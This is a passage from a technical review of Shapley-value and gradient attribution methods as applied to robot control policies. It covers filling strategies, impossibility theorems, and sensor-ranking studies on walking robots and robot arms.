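| Shapley value of the camera | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the third row differs. Marginal filling combines the camera's 1.0 with lidar readings from other moments, and the braking averages 0.5. Conditional filling uses only states in which the camera reads 1.0. The lidar also reads 1.0 in all of them, so the camera gets half the credit for a command that the policy computes without using the camera. Janzing and colleagues give the same example, a function of two binary inputs that ignores one of them, and get the same 0.25.

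Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional average, which is hard to compute, so they approximate it with the marginal average. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the better definition. They distinguish a property of the world from the number fed into the algorithm. An obstacle affects both the camera and the lidar, but an engineer can set the policy's camera input to any number without changing its lidar input. Conditional filling mixes the effect of that number with the effects of the inputs that usually vary with it. Marginal filling measures the effect of the number itself by holding it fixed and letting the other inputs vary as they normally do.

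The main objection is that marginal filling creates impossible states. On a walking robot, it may combine the joint angles of a bent leg with the foot position of a straight one. As with an impossible baseline, training did not shape the policy's response to such states, and Beechey and colleagues consider the resulting differences uninterpretable. They also see little practical value in guaranteeing that unused inputs score zero, because neural networks tend to use every input at least slightly.

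### When each answer is the wanted one

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither kind of filling is right in general, and test each on a task that suits it. In the first test, they trained a linear model on peer-to-peer loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to the population average. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because the marginal value of a feature in such a model is its weight times its distance from the average, which is also how far the prediction moves when the feature is reset.

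For the other task, they wanted to learn about leukaemia patients and used a model only as a means to do so. They took real gene activity measurements from the patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a linear model of a type that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. The ranking with conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credits genes that the model doesn't use but that are correlated with ones it does.

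An engineer who wants to know how a camera failure would affect the robot with the lidar-only policy needs the marginal score. The camera's marginal score is zero, and the braking stays the same when the camera fails. The conditional score of 0.25 could be dangerous if someone took it as evidence that the camera is a backup. If the lidar failed and read 0, this robot would not brake, however clearly the camera showed the obstacle.

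Conditional filling is suited to finding which sensors carry the information behind a command. If a camera scores as high as the lidar, it might be able to replace the lidar in a new policy, but only retraining can show whether that works. Conditional filling can also reveal a dependence on something that isn't an input. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths using four features, including waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index still received credit because it is correlated with the features the model used. They suggest using conditional filling to detect when a model indirectly relies on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded.

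A third option, causal filling, changes the absent readings only if the present ones cause them to change. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) actively sets a coalition's inputs to their values and gives the absent inputs the values that would follow. An obstacle causes both the lidar and the camera reading, and neither reading causes the other. Setting the camera to 1.0 therefore does not change the lidar reading, and the scores are 0.5 and 0, as with marginal filling.

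When one input does cause another, causal filling can pass credit from the effect to its cause, but not from the cause to its effect. Suppose the angle of an arm's joint determines the distance between its gripper and a fixed lever, with both scaled to read 1.0 now and 0.5 on average. If the policy uses only the distance, setting the joint angle also sets the distance, so each scores 0.25. If the policy uses only the joint angle, setting the distance reading doesn't move the joint, so the joint angle scores 0.5 and the distance scores 0.

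### An arm that moves a lever

Two studies from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology applied these methods to a real robot arm. In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) trained a policy to turn a lever from a random starting angle to within 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) of a random goal angle. They trained it entirely in two simulators. The policy takes 20 numbers as input, including joint angles and velocities, the gripper's position relative to the lever's base, and the current and desired lever angles. It outputs movements for three joints and a signal to open or close the gripper.

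Remman and Lekkas ran five episodes on the real arm, used four as background data and explained the fifth. They used Deep SHAP, a faster alternative to KernelSHAP that works backwards through the network and, like KernelSHAP, treats the inputs as independent. The current and desired lever angles ranked highest, followed by the gripper's horizontal and vertical distance from the lever's base. The joint angles contributed surprisingly little, given that three of the four outputs move those joints. Remman and Lekkas suspected that correlations between the inputs had distorted the scores.

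Another reason to read this ranking with care is that the position of the lever's base had to score zero. The lever and the arm were attached to the same wooden plate, so that position was constant in all five episodes, and any reading that equals its baseline scores zero. Remman and Lekkas also cite earlier work on how the choice of background data affects SHAP scores.

A second study, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas's *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021), followed up the suspicion about correlations. They reduced the inputs to eight: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, its horizontal and vertical distance from the lever, and the current and desired lever angles. They recorded 15 episodes on the real arm and explained three moments, when the arm pushed the lever, grasped it and pulled it. They compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP, which replaces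 marginal filling with causal filling. Causal SHAP required them to specify which inputs influence which, so they put the desired lever angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper's opening and distances, and the current lever angle last.

KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, and causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. The difference was clearest during the pull, when the two distances accounted for over half of KernelSHAP's total for three of the four outputs. With the lever fixed in place, the joint angles determine the distances, so the two groups largely carry the same information. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal result because a policy that controls the joints should need their positions.

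That preference rests on intuition. Causal filling passes credit from effects to causes, so the ordering made a shift towards the joints likely. Neither study replaced a joint reading during a run to see whether the arm's movements changed. Both results can be correct. The KernelSHAP scores suggest that the network computes its commands mainly from the distance readings, and the causal scores also reflect how those distances depend on the joints.

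Causal SHAP gave the current lever angle the lowest score overall. Remman and colleagues call this curious, since the arm has to know where the lever is to grasp it, and they think some of the lever angle's credit went to inputs earlier in the causal ordering. The arm's joints can move the lever only after contact, so one ordering for the whole task doesn't fit the arm's approach to the lever. They also point out that their software made them list the joint angles as a cause of the gripper's opening, which isn't necessarily true, and include the desired lever angle in the ordering, though it has no causal link to the other inputs.

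### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The lever scores explain motor commands. Beechey and colleagues argue that users of reinforcement learning also need explanations of what the commands achieve. Their framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), applies the Shapley formula to three quantities:

- Behaviour is the probability of an action, or the average command if the actions are continuous.
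- The outcome is the return that the agent collects.
- A prediction is an estimate of that return, by the agent or by an observer.

To explain behaviour, SVERL mainly uses conditional filling, which averages the policy's action over all states that match the visible readings, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy restricted to those readings comes closer to the original in mean squared error.

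To explain an outcome, SVERL has the agent act on this partial information in the state under study and on full information everywhere else. A coalition's value is the resulting return. For the self-driving car that follows road signs, each turn gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 10. The sign at the first junction contributes nothing because both routes are equally long. At the second junction, turning left reaches the destination for a return of 9, while turning right leads off the map for a return of −1. A car that can't see the sign picks at random and averages 4, so the sign contributes 5.

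Each sign shows a direction and a distance, and how the 5 units of return are split between them depends on how removed features are filled in. If a car without the direction guesses at random, the direction gets all 5. With conditional filling, each gets 2.5, because the car encounters each distance at only one junction, so the distance alone identifies the correct turn. The unused camera example works the same way, with braking in place of return.

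Two inputs that both matter can rank differently by their effect on behaviour than by their effect on outcomes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* describes an agent on a small grid that observes its x and y coordinates. In one square, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best move, but they contribute equally to the return because x also makes the worst move more likely.

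Predictions and outcomes are easy to confuse because both concern the return. Beechey and colleagues show the difference with tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. An agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so the expected return is zero on every board. Hiding a square never changes that prediction, so every square scores zero in the explanation of the prediction. But when the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent must block, an agent that couldn't see those marks might play elsewhere and lose. The two marks therefore get the most credit in the explanation of the outcome.

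According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning didn't explain outcomes. Some researchers applied SHAP to the value function, the part of an agent that estimates future return. Its estimates are based on the agent seeing every input when it acts, so hiding an input changes the estimate but not the agent's actions. Others, including Remman and colleagues in the lever study, applied SHAP to the policy. Their scores, computed with marginal filling, explain the policy's commands but not the results of those commands. Neither approach measured the return an agent gets when it acts on partial information. This criticism doesn't invalidate the lever scores as explanations of what moved the joints, but the scores can't show which readings the arm needed to get the lever to its goal.

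An outcome score for a single state measures the effect of a momentary glitch, because the agent sees every input again in the next state. The global version in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* hides an input in every state, so it better matches a sensor that has died. Averaging behaviour scores over a run cannot replace the global version. Beechey and colleagues prove that with conditional filling, each input's signed scores average to exactly zero over the states the policy visits, because each score measures a departure from the policy's average behaviour and the departures cancel. A ranking over a whole run therefore has to use absolute values or some other summary of these scores.

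### Learning to approximate the scores

Exact SVERL scores require an average over all states for every coalition, which is feasible only in small games. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate them. One network learns to predict the policy's action probabilities when a marker value replaces a random set of inputs. Many states look the same once those inputs are hidden, so the network's most accurate prediction is the average of the probabilities over those states, which is conditional filling. Another network learns to output the Shapley values for any state, with KernelSHAP's weighted fit as its training objective. To explain outcomes, a further network estimates the return of an agent that acts on partial information in one chosen state.

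Beechey and Şimşek checked the method, FastSVERL, on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states and eight inputs, where they could compute the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all the networks they tested, which still allows a typical error of almost 0.1. A network that learned from another network's estimates was less accurate than one that learned from exact values, because errors accumulated. Replacing those estimates with single randomly drawn states removed this source of error and halved the training time.

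In larger versions of the game, with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training for behaviour scores still converged after roughly a million updates. This shows that the method is computationally feasible at that size, but not that its scores are right, because nobody can compute the exact values to compare them with. In tests on grids of different sizes, the computation required grew mainly with the number of states, and adding inputs made little difference.

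All of these experiments used discrete actions, and none involved a robot. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to extend to continuous actions but consider continuous states a harder problem. Conditional filling needs many recorded states with the same visible readings, but a robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly. They suggest training a model of which states the policy visits to fill the gaps between recorded ones.

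## Mathematical limits on what an attribution can show

Even an exactly computed score does not determine how a command would change if the reading changed. An engineer who learns that the lidar contributed 1.0 to the braking may conclude that a higher lidar reading would make the robot brake harder. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad family of methods, such a conclusion can be no more reliable than a guess.

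### One score, three slopes

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change from the baseline output, which can be an average over many states. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal filling have both properties.

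If a policy has only one input, completeness alone determines the score. Suppose three policies set the braking from a single lidar reading, which is 1.0 now and 0 at the baseline:

| Policy | Braking as the reading goes from 0 to 1.0 | Score | Slope at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily from 0 to 1.0 | 1.0 | +1 |
| B | Rises to 1.0 at a reading of 0.5, then stays there | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | Rises to 1.2 at a reading of 0.6, then falls to 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

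The score is the same whether the robot's braking increases, stays the same or decreases as the obstacle gets closer. Policies that behave alike near the current reading can also have different scores. For example, a fourth policy could match A for all readings near 1.0 but also brake at 1.0 when the path is clear, which would make its score 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof uses the same freedom. They fix any behaviour near the current reading, then change the function farther from that reading until the score takes whatever value they choose. For a policy with many inputs, they add up one such function per input, and because the attribution method is linear, they can set each score separately.

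The theorem compares a user's decisions with guessing. The user sees only the scores and must decide between two descriptions of the policy, such as "braking rises with the reading" and "braking falls with the reading". The specificity of the user's decision rule is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first description when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the true description. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting the first description gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The theorem states that specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1 for any rule, so no rule has a higher total than guessing.

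The worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined the average case. One of their simple families consists of the models ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the current input is 1 and the baseline inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope at the current input is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of draws, the score is negative even though the output is rising.

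The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It correctly gives +1, 0 and −0.5 for the three braking policies, but it is only reliable for small enough changes in the reading. How small depends on the policy and can't be determined from the gradient. Policy C has the same slope down to a reading of 0.6, but another policy with that slope at 1.0 could have its slope change sign at 0.99.

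### Whether a robot policy meets the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the reading can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes readings outside the range in question. Joint angles and distances usually satisfy this, but a foot-contact reading that is either 0 or 1 does not. The output can be a list of numbers, so the theorem also covers continuous commands to several motors.

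The theorem also holds for physically linked sensors, because it allows correlated inputs and a more general version covers groups of inputs. However, the basic theorem concerns a change in one reading while the others stay fixed, and a real knee can't bend without moving the foot. To learn about a real movement, an engineer has to change the linked readings together. The theorem doesn't cover conditional filling, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for it.

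The remaining assumption is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the current reading and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions, but training may never produce them. For example, a policy trained on sensible demonstrations is unlikely to brake less as an obstacle approaches. The theorem therefore shows that completeness and linearity can't justify trusting a trained policy's scores, not that those scores are misleading. The justification has to come from knowledge of the policy or from tests. In Bilodeau and colleagues' own tests on trained classifiers, the results were often close to those of guessing.

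### What the Shapley average hides

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object to Shapley values in particular because the effect of changing one input is only one of the many contributions that the Shapley value averages. In the two-sensor braking example, the camera scores 0.45 even though removing it changes nothing.

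The averaging can also hide large differences between inputs that are multiplied together. Suppose a command is the product of two independent readings that each average zero. If the readings are now 10 and 0.1, the command is 1.0. Each reading scores 0.5, because the average command is zero when either is missing. But raising the second reading by 0.1 doubles the command, while raising the first by 0.1 adds only 1%. Kumar and colleagues show that the inputs to such a product get equal scores whatever their sizes. Sensors on a robot are rarely independent, but with two inputs and marginal filling, the scores stay equal even if the inputs are correlated.

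Kumar and colleagues trace this problem to the linearity axiom, which suits additive models and which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient". Without it, the Shapley formula would not be the only one that satisfies the remaining axioms.

They also note that the scores measure departure from the average output, which may not correspond to any real situation. This matters for continuous actions. Suppose a policy steers around a post by turning 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. Its average command is straight ahead, into the post. The scores would explain why the robot turned left instead of going straight, but an engineer probably wants to know why it turned left instead of right.

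Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal filling a catch-22. Conditional filling requires a model of how all the inputs depend on one another, and marginal filling runs the policy on impossible inputs. They cite researchers who exploited the second weakness by building models that discriminated illegally on real data but not on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates.

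Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal filling has a formal version that addresses part of this objection. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value set by hand, it reads

E[ F | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ F(x_S, X_absent) ]

The right-hand side is marginal filling. It only requires knowing that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any policy. It doesn't require knowing whether the joint angles cause the foot position, so the argument still holds when sensors are linked and actions are continuous.

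But the argument applies only when one sensor's reading changes independently of the others, as when a frozen encoder keeps reporting an old angle while the other sensors work normally. The resulting combination of readings may be physically impossible, but the policy would still receive it. The argument doesn't fit a leg that bends, because the joint and foot readings then change together. *Causal Shapley Values* addresses this case by dividing an input's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other inputs. The formula also describes only a single decision, before the robot has acted on the frozen reading.

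### A reading that decides the command and scores zero

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley scores with a logical test of relevance. A set of inputs is sufficient if holding them at their current values guarantees the current output, whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. Huang and Marques-Silva found functions in which a relevant input scores zero and others in which an irrelevant input scores higher than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

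Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example with only two inputs. Their numbers could describe a gripper with a contact sensor and a camera:

| Contact sensor | Camera | Grip command |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | No object | −0.5 (open) |
| No contact | Object | 1.5 |
| Contact | No object | 1.0 |
| Contact | Object | 1.0 |

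The gripper is touching the object and the camera sees it, so the command is 1.0. The contact reading alone guarantees this command, so it is relevant and the camera is not. Létoffé and colleagues assume that all four combinations of readings are equally likely, which makes the average command 0.75. Revealing the contact reading first raises the average from 0.75 to 1.0, and revealing it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1.0. These changes average to 0, so the contact sensor scores 0. Revealing the camera reading adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so the camera scores 0.25 and gets all the credit.

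Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to models with continuous outputs, including smooth models and models whose output can change only at a limited rate, so the problem can also occur in policies with continuous actions. They assume that the inputs are independent, which is untrue of most robots, but the ranking can also be wrong when inputs are dependent. For example, if the contact sensor and the camera always agree, and each is on half the time, marginal filling gives the contact sensor a score of 0.25 and the camera 0.5, while conditional filling gives each 0.375.

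These results show that misleading scores exist but do not measure how common they are. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* suggests studying their frequency. The test of relevance needs adapting for continuous commands, because a neural network usually responds at least slightly to every reading, so almost every reading would count as relevant. Létoffé and colleagues solve this by treating two outputs as equal if they differ by less than a chosen threshold. A different threshold may produce a different list of relevant sensors.

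*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations because they count sets of inputs that should be disallowed. That conclusion is too strong for some purposes, since the camera's Shapley value of 0.25 correctly reflects that the camera would influence the grip if the contact reading were missing. But an engineer who asks which reading determined this command would get the wrong answer.

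### Sensors that always agree

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it tells a user something beyond the output itself, by ruling out some of the ways the model might behave on other inputs from the data. They prove that SHAP scores with marginal filling are uninformative for a class of step-like functions with two inputs that are always equal.

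If a lidar and a camera always give the same reading, a policy that brakes by the lidar alone behaves exactly like one that brakes by the camera alone, yet marginal filling gives the two policies opposite scores. The scores therefore can't show how the robot brakes in normal operation. The two policies would brake differently only if a sensor failed, which would create inputs outside the data covered by Günther and colleagues' definition. Their proof requires exact agreement between the sensors and step-like functions, so it doesn't automatically extend to noisy sensors or smooth motor commands.

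Redundant sensors can also make rankings unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if two inputs carry much the same information, no ranking can be faithful to each trained model, stay stable across retraining and order every pair of inputs all at once. For example, a policy trained with one random seed may rely mostly on the first of two redundant sensors, while a policy trained with another seed may rely mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to both policies has to flip between them, so one that stays the same must either be wrong about one policy or declare a tie.

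The proof needs only two such policies to exist, so it applies to continuous actions. Two identical cameras would probably meet this condition. An accurate encoder and a noisy estimate of the same angle might not, since training could favour the encoder every time. Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average the scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which gives interchangeable inputs nearly equal scores. But this requires training at least 25 policies, and the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, while an engineer investigating a failure needs to know about the one policy on the robot.

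Another remedy is to score linked inputs as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one group of correlated inputs is enough to make standard attribution fail, even on very simple functions, and that grouped attributions can overcome this. An engineer could give the joint angles and the foot positions a single score, but that score would not show how much the policy relies on each.

### Ways to regain a guarantee

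One response to the theorems is to restrict the class of models. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, even if their slope is bounded, because the slope can change abruptly next to the current input. Gradients become informative if the slope's rate of change is also bounded. SHAP scores with marginal filling are informative for decision trees only if the depth is limited. The negative results hold even if the user receives any finite number of explanations.

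A policy network with smooth activations and bounded weights can satisfy the condition for gradients, but a ReLU network doesn't in general, because its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Günther and colleagues also prove that a gradient is informative if it is stable around the current input, so an engineer could establish this for one state at a time. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out some behaviour, even if it doesn't answer the engineer's question.

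Another response is to keep the Shapley formula and change the value function, which defines what each coalition is worth. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value that might overcome the drawbacks of SHAP scores. In the gripper example, a coalition could be worth 1 if its readings alone guarantee the current command and 0 otherwise. The contact sensor would then score 1 and the camera 0, as the test of relevance requires. On a robot with dozens of continuous readings, however, computing a coalition's worth would require checking whether any setting of the absent readings could change the command.

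The outcome scores of Beechey and colleagues also use a different value function, the return, but Kumar and colleagues' objection to averaging still applies. The return lost when the camera fails is the return with all inputs minus the return with all inputs except the camera. The Shapley value averages this difference with the camera's contributions when other sensors are missing too.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether raising a reading by up to 0.05 can raise the command by 0.01 or more, and the command never changes by more than the reading does. Five evenly spaced queries are enough to detect such a rise, because it can't appear and disappear between two queries that are 0.01 apart. The limit on the rate of change would not make the attribution scores reliable, because the impossibility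 theorem also holds for models with such a limit.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs that each change by up to 5%, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 queries to detect an output change of more than 1% with a sensitivity above 90% and no false alarms. That is feasible for single decisions of a small policy. Testing whether the robot still completes its task requires a whole rollout per query, and at one minute each, 20,000 rollouts would occupy a real arm for two weeks. Even then, the guarantee wouldn't apply to task success, because a tiny change in a reading can turn success into failure.

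## Measurements on walking robots and robot arms

No theorem determines whether the ranking for a particular trained policy is right, so the evidence has to come from measurements. Yu and colleagues' measurements are unusually complete because they ranked the sensor channels of their simulated walking robot and then trained new policies on only the top-ranked ones.

### Nine channels on a four-legged robot

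The robot learned three skills: getting up after a fall, trotting and bounding. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs move together, and in a bound, the front and rear pairs alternate. Yu and colleagues scored 12 separately trained policies for each gait. For getting up, they scored four policies, each starting from the robot's back, left side and right side. They used integrated gradients to score each of the 64 inputs at every time step, then averaged the scores within each channel and expressed each average as a share of the total for all nine channels.

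Four channels accounted for about 80% of the total attribution: joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity. Joint velocities, joint torques, foot positions, foot contact and body position made up the rest.

The highest-ranked channel changed during a movement. As the robot got up, gravity ranked highest while it rolled over, and joint positions ranked highest while it rose to its feet. Within each stride of a trot or bound, the top rank alternated between joint positions and linear velocity. Among individual joints, the rear hips scored highly in the trot because they swing through a wide range to push the robot forward, and the front knees outscored the rear knees in the bound because they absorb the landing.

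The same four channels ranked highest when the robot trotted and bounded over blocks up to 3 centimetres high, when it moved at one, two or five strides per second, and when the foot sensors reported force instead of contact. Ranking each channel by its highest score instead of its mean moved gravity ahead of joint positions but left the top four unchanged. The evidence is therefore stronger for which channels belong in the top four than for their order. But all these checks used similar training and the same baseline of zero, so they could not detect a bias from either.

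### Retraining on the top-ranked channels

To test the ranking, Yu and colleagues trained new policies on a short list of channels for each skill. They also trained policies on only the five low-ranked channels. The table compares both with policies trained on all channels. The input counts for the gaits include the two-number clock signal.

| Skill | Channels kept | Inputs | Performance, kept channels | Forward speed, low-ranked channels |
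|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Joint positions, gravity | 15 instead of 64 | 94.7% | – |
| Trotting | The same plus linear velocity | 20 instead of 66 | 99.1% | 11.7% |
| Bounding | The same plus angular velocity | 23 instead of 66 | 93.7% | 5.9% |

The policies with the short lists also coped with disturbances, averaging 99.7% of the full policies' performance when a 10-kilogram box hit the robot at 11 metres per second and 98.1% on loose rubble. The robot also learned to pace and gallop with the channels chosen for bounding, although neither gait was used in the ranking.

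The performance figures are averages of five measures, which for the gaits are forward speed, heading, body height, body orientation and low torque. A robot that stands still can do well on the last three. The trotting policy with the low-ranked channels hardly moved, reaching 11.7% on speed and 57.3% on heading, but its average would still be 74% if it matched the full policy on the other three measures. The 93.7% average for bounding is therefore a larger loss than it appears. In one example, the robot took 1.84 seconds to get up from its back with the short list of channels and 1.48 seconds with all of them.

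Even so, the contrast in speed is large enough to show that the top-ranked channels suffice for these gaits and that the other five alone do not. The benchmark compares whole groups of channels, so it can't show whether the robot would still have trotted if only the gravity channel had been removed, or whether a different short list would have worked as well.

The comparison also changed the starting poses as well as the channels. The policies with all channels started each training episode in a random pose. The policies with the short lists started in poses the researchers chose by hand, five for getting up, six for trotting and four for bounding. Most random poses are unbalanced and teach the robot little about walking, so the chosen poses make learning easier. Removing channels may therefore have lowered performance by more than the 5.3, 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points in the results, with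 the better starts making up part of the loss.

Yu and colleagues think that training from the chosen poses led the robot to learn more conservative movements. When they repeatedly replayed two strides of recorded commands without sensor feedback, the replays from the short-list policies were usually more stable. They also plotted learning curves for policies with the short lists and random starts, which helps to separate the effects of the two changes, but the percentages in the table come from policies with both changes. Separating the effects fully would also require policies with all nine channels and the chosen poses.

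Getting up was an exception. One policy trained on the five low-ranked channels performed about as well as the full policy, although training succeeded much less often. Those channels must therefore contain enough information for the task, despite their low scores. Foot positions are a likely source, because they depend on the joint angles and a network can learn to infer the angles from them. The original policies received the joint angles directly, so they had little reason to learn this.

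### What training built into the ranking

Joint positions scored high partly because of how the policy was trained. It outputs a desired position for each joint, and the training objective penalized the distance between the desired and measured positions to keep movements smooth and torques low. A policy that copied the twelve joint readings to its output would incur no penalty, so the objective rewarded a strong dependence on joint positions. These policies do depend strongly on them, but the ranking might differ for a policy that outputs torques or was trained without this penalty.

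The zero baseline also favours joint positions. The A1's knees bend between 52.5 and 154.5 degrees, so a knee reading is always at least 0.92 radians from zero. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's average gradient by its distance from the baseline, so joint velocities score nothing when they pass through zero, which they do repeatedly during a stride. Yu and colleagues report no ranking with another baseline, such as a normal standing posture, so it is unclear whether joint positions would still rank first.

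The clock signal may explain why foot contact ranked low. When Yu and colleagues scored the signal alongside the sensors, it accounted for 28% of the total in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any sensor channel. Counting it would lower the share of the four leading channels from about 80% to roughly 58% in trotting and 50% in bounding, without changing their order.

The clock signal matters more for what the policy learned, because 47.6% of the maximum reward for the gaits came from putting the feet down on a set schedule. Once the robot keeps to that schedule, a contact sensor mostly duplicates the information in the clock signal. Yu and colleagues found that the clock and foot contact were correlated, and they acknowledge that the clock and the simple terrain may both have reduced the contribution of foot contact. The clock's score peaked around the moments when feet landed or lifted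 off. Yu and colleagues suggest that load readings might matter more if sensor feedback could adjust the clock, as it can in some other walking controllers.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the policies for getting up had no clock and foot contact was still outside their top group. But an engineer who left out the foot sensors because of these results would be relying on evidence from a robot that walks to a fixed rhythm on nearly predictable ground.

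### Later results on other walking robots

*Acrobotics* (2025) trained a four-legged robot on an obstacle course, then repeated the training with each part of the proprioceptive input removed in turn. Performance suffered most without the body's linear velocity, the joint positions or the robot's previous action. Linear velocity and joint positions are also in the top group on the A1. The previous action was not an input there, and a ranking covers only the inputs that the developers included. Every removal changed the results measurably, whereas Yu and colleagues concluded that a robot can do without five of its nine channels with little loss of performance. The harder course may explain the difference. Comparing all policies after 5,000 training iterations may also have contributed, since a policy with fewer inputs might catch up later.

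*Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a humanoid that uses even fewer kinds of measurement than the short lists include. Its policy was trained in simulation, and the real robot walks and withstands pushes using only the readings from its joint encoders. It has no direct measurement of gravity, angular velocity or linear velocity, which are three of the four channels that Yu and colleagues call essential. The researchers also trained an estimator to predict those three quantities from the policy's inputs. A robot may well need to know which way it is leaning, but it can sometimes infer this from its joints, so the high rank of gravity on the A1 doesn't establish that a walking robot needs a sensor for it.

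*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* shows that contribution and retraining can rank two reference-motion encoders differently on the same robot. One encoder uses wavelets to describe the motion by its rhythms, and the other compresses the motion without that structure. On the four-legged robot, the unstructured encoder worked better when it was the only one, but the policy trained with both relied mainly on the wavelet encoder. On the humanoid, the policy relied mainly on the unstructured encoder, although the wavelet encoder could support the task when trained alone.

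The ranking did help with its intended purpose, deciding what to improve. Giving the wavelet encoder more detailed information substantially improved the four-legged robot and made little difference to the humanoid. But an engineer who had used the same ranking to choose a single encoder for the four-legged robot would have picked the worse one.

### Camera against joints in robot arms

Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, measured how much robot-arm policies rely on the camera image and how much on the arm's own joints in four tasks. In simulation, a two-joint arm reached for a target, and seven-joint arms inserted a peg into a hole and opened a door. A real two-armed Baxter robot passed a block from its right gripper to its left.

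A separate small network controls the robot in each task. Its first layers reduce the camera image to a set of locations called feature points. Later layers combine these points with the joint positions and velocities and compute a torque for each motor. In the simulated reaching task, the network also takes the position and velocity of the arm's tip as input.

Kim and Choi used three attribution methods. Two of them, deep Taylor decomposition and relative attributing propagation, pass relevance back through the network layer by layer, much as LRP does. The third, guided backpropagation, is a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass. Controlled tests have raised doubts about both kinds of method.

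Applying them to motor torques required two changes. Image classifiers usually have positive inputs and outputs, but a negative torque turns a joint the other way. Suppose one unit in the network raises the shoulder torque by 2 and lowers the elbow torque by 2. Its relevance would be +2 for one motor and −2 for the other, so its total would be zero even though it moves both joints. Kim and Choi reverse the signs of the weights that lead to a negative torque, which makes the unit's relevance 4. They treat negative sensor readings in a similar way. The scores then measure how strongly an input drives the motors, regardless of direction.

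Even after this fix, the deep Taylor rule credits only contributions that push a torque in the direction it takes. If one input pushes a torque up by 3 and another pulls it down by 1, the torque is 2 and the first input gets all the relevance. An input that mainly restrains the arm can therefore score low even if the arm would overshoot without it.

Kim and Choi's second change was to weight each motor by the calculated distance that a unit of its torque, acting alone, would move the tip of the arm. A given torque at the shoulder usually moves the tip further than the same torque at the wrist. If it moves the tip five times as far, the shoulder's relevance counts five times as much. This gives the combined score a physical meaning, but it also favours inputs that guide large movements of the tip. Turning the wrist to line up a peg may hardly move the tip, so the inputs that guide this turn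 count for little.

Averaged over each movement, relevance was divided as follows:

| Task | Image | Joint and arm readings |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, simulated | 20% | 80% |
| Peg insertion, simulated | 60% | 40% |
| Door opening, simulated | 30% | 70% |
| Reaching, real Baxter | 35% | 65% |

Velocity readings contributed least in every task. The three methods agreed on the general pattern, with slight differences for peg insertion. Two of the methods already multiply a slope by the reading, and Kim and Choi also multiplied the guided backpropagation scores by the reading to make the comparison fair, so all three share an implicit baseline of zero. Kim and Choi take the agreement as a check on reliability, but the check is limited because the methods would share any error that baseline causes.

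### How the balance shifts during a movement

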